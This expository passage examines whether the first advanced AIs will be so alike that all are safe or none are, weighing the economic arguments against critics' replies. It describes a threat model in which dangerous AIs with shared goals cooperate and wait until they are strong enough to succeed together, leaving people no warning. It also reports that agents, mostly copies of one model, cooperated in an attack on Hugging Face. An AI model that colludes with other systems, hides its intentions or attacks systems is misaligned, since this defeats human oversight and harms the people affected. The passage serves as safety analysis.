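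Groups of five models chosen by this method gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This useful but modest gain suggests that an employer who copied people with different opinions might get less protection than expected if those people had reached their opinions in the same way.

### Whether advanced AIs will be alike

Since 2020, AI safety researchers have debated whether the first very advanced AIs will be so similar that either all of them are safe or none are. The case for similarity is mostly economic. Training such a system will probably cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to different jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent the same system than to build one. Those that build their own will probably follow a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be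 expensive. If developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, a dangerous system could also pass on its goals to its successors.

On this view, people could not count on safe AIs to protect them from dangerous ones, because the two kinds would not exist at the same time. Dangerous systems with similar goals could also cooperate easily. They might all wait until they were strong enough to succeed together, so that no failed attempt warned people.

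Critics reply that anyone who calls systems alike must say in what respect. Two AIs could use the same learning method but have different goals because their developers trained them further for different jobs. Defenders of the argument answer that once a system is general enough, such training mostly determines which task it does and leaves its goals unchanged.

Critics also point out that people have very similar brains and still go to war and fail to reach agreements. Even identical minds can be rivals if each wants something for itself. If a man who wants to be president were copied a thousand times, each copy would want a different president, but copies of a woman who wants to eradicate malaria would all want the same thing. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that copying AIs whose goals don't refer to themselves would produce "a population of identically motivated agents".

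One critic suggested that people are more alike than AI systems will be, since nearly all humans grow up in similar surroundings. An AI that predicts protein shapes and one that writes essays, by contrast, learn from completely different material. But this compares people with AIs of every kind, and AIs that do the same job for rival employers may be much more alike than AIs in general. Similarly, the fighter planes of rival countries in the Second World War closely resembled one another, although flying machines in general range from balloons to rockets.

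The shared errors of today's leading models support the economic case up to a point, because they show that separate companies can produce similar systems. But two models that choose the same wrong answer on a quiz may still have different goals, so those errors are weak evidence about whether future AIs will share goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all of them copies of one model, are more relevant. They cooperated readily, but they acted while people could still stop them, so in this case people got a warning.
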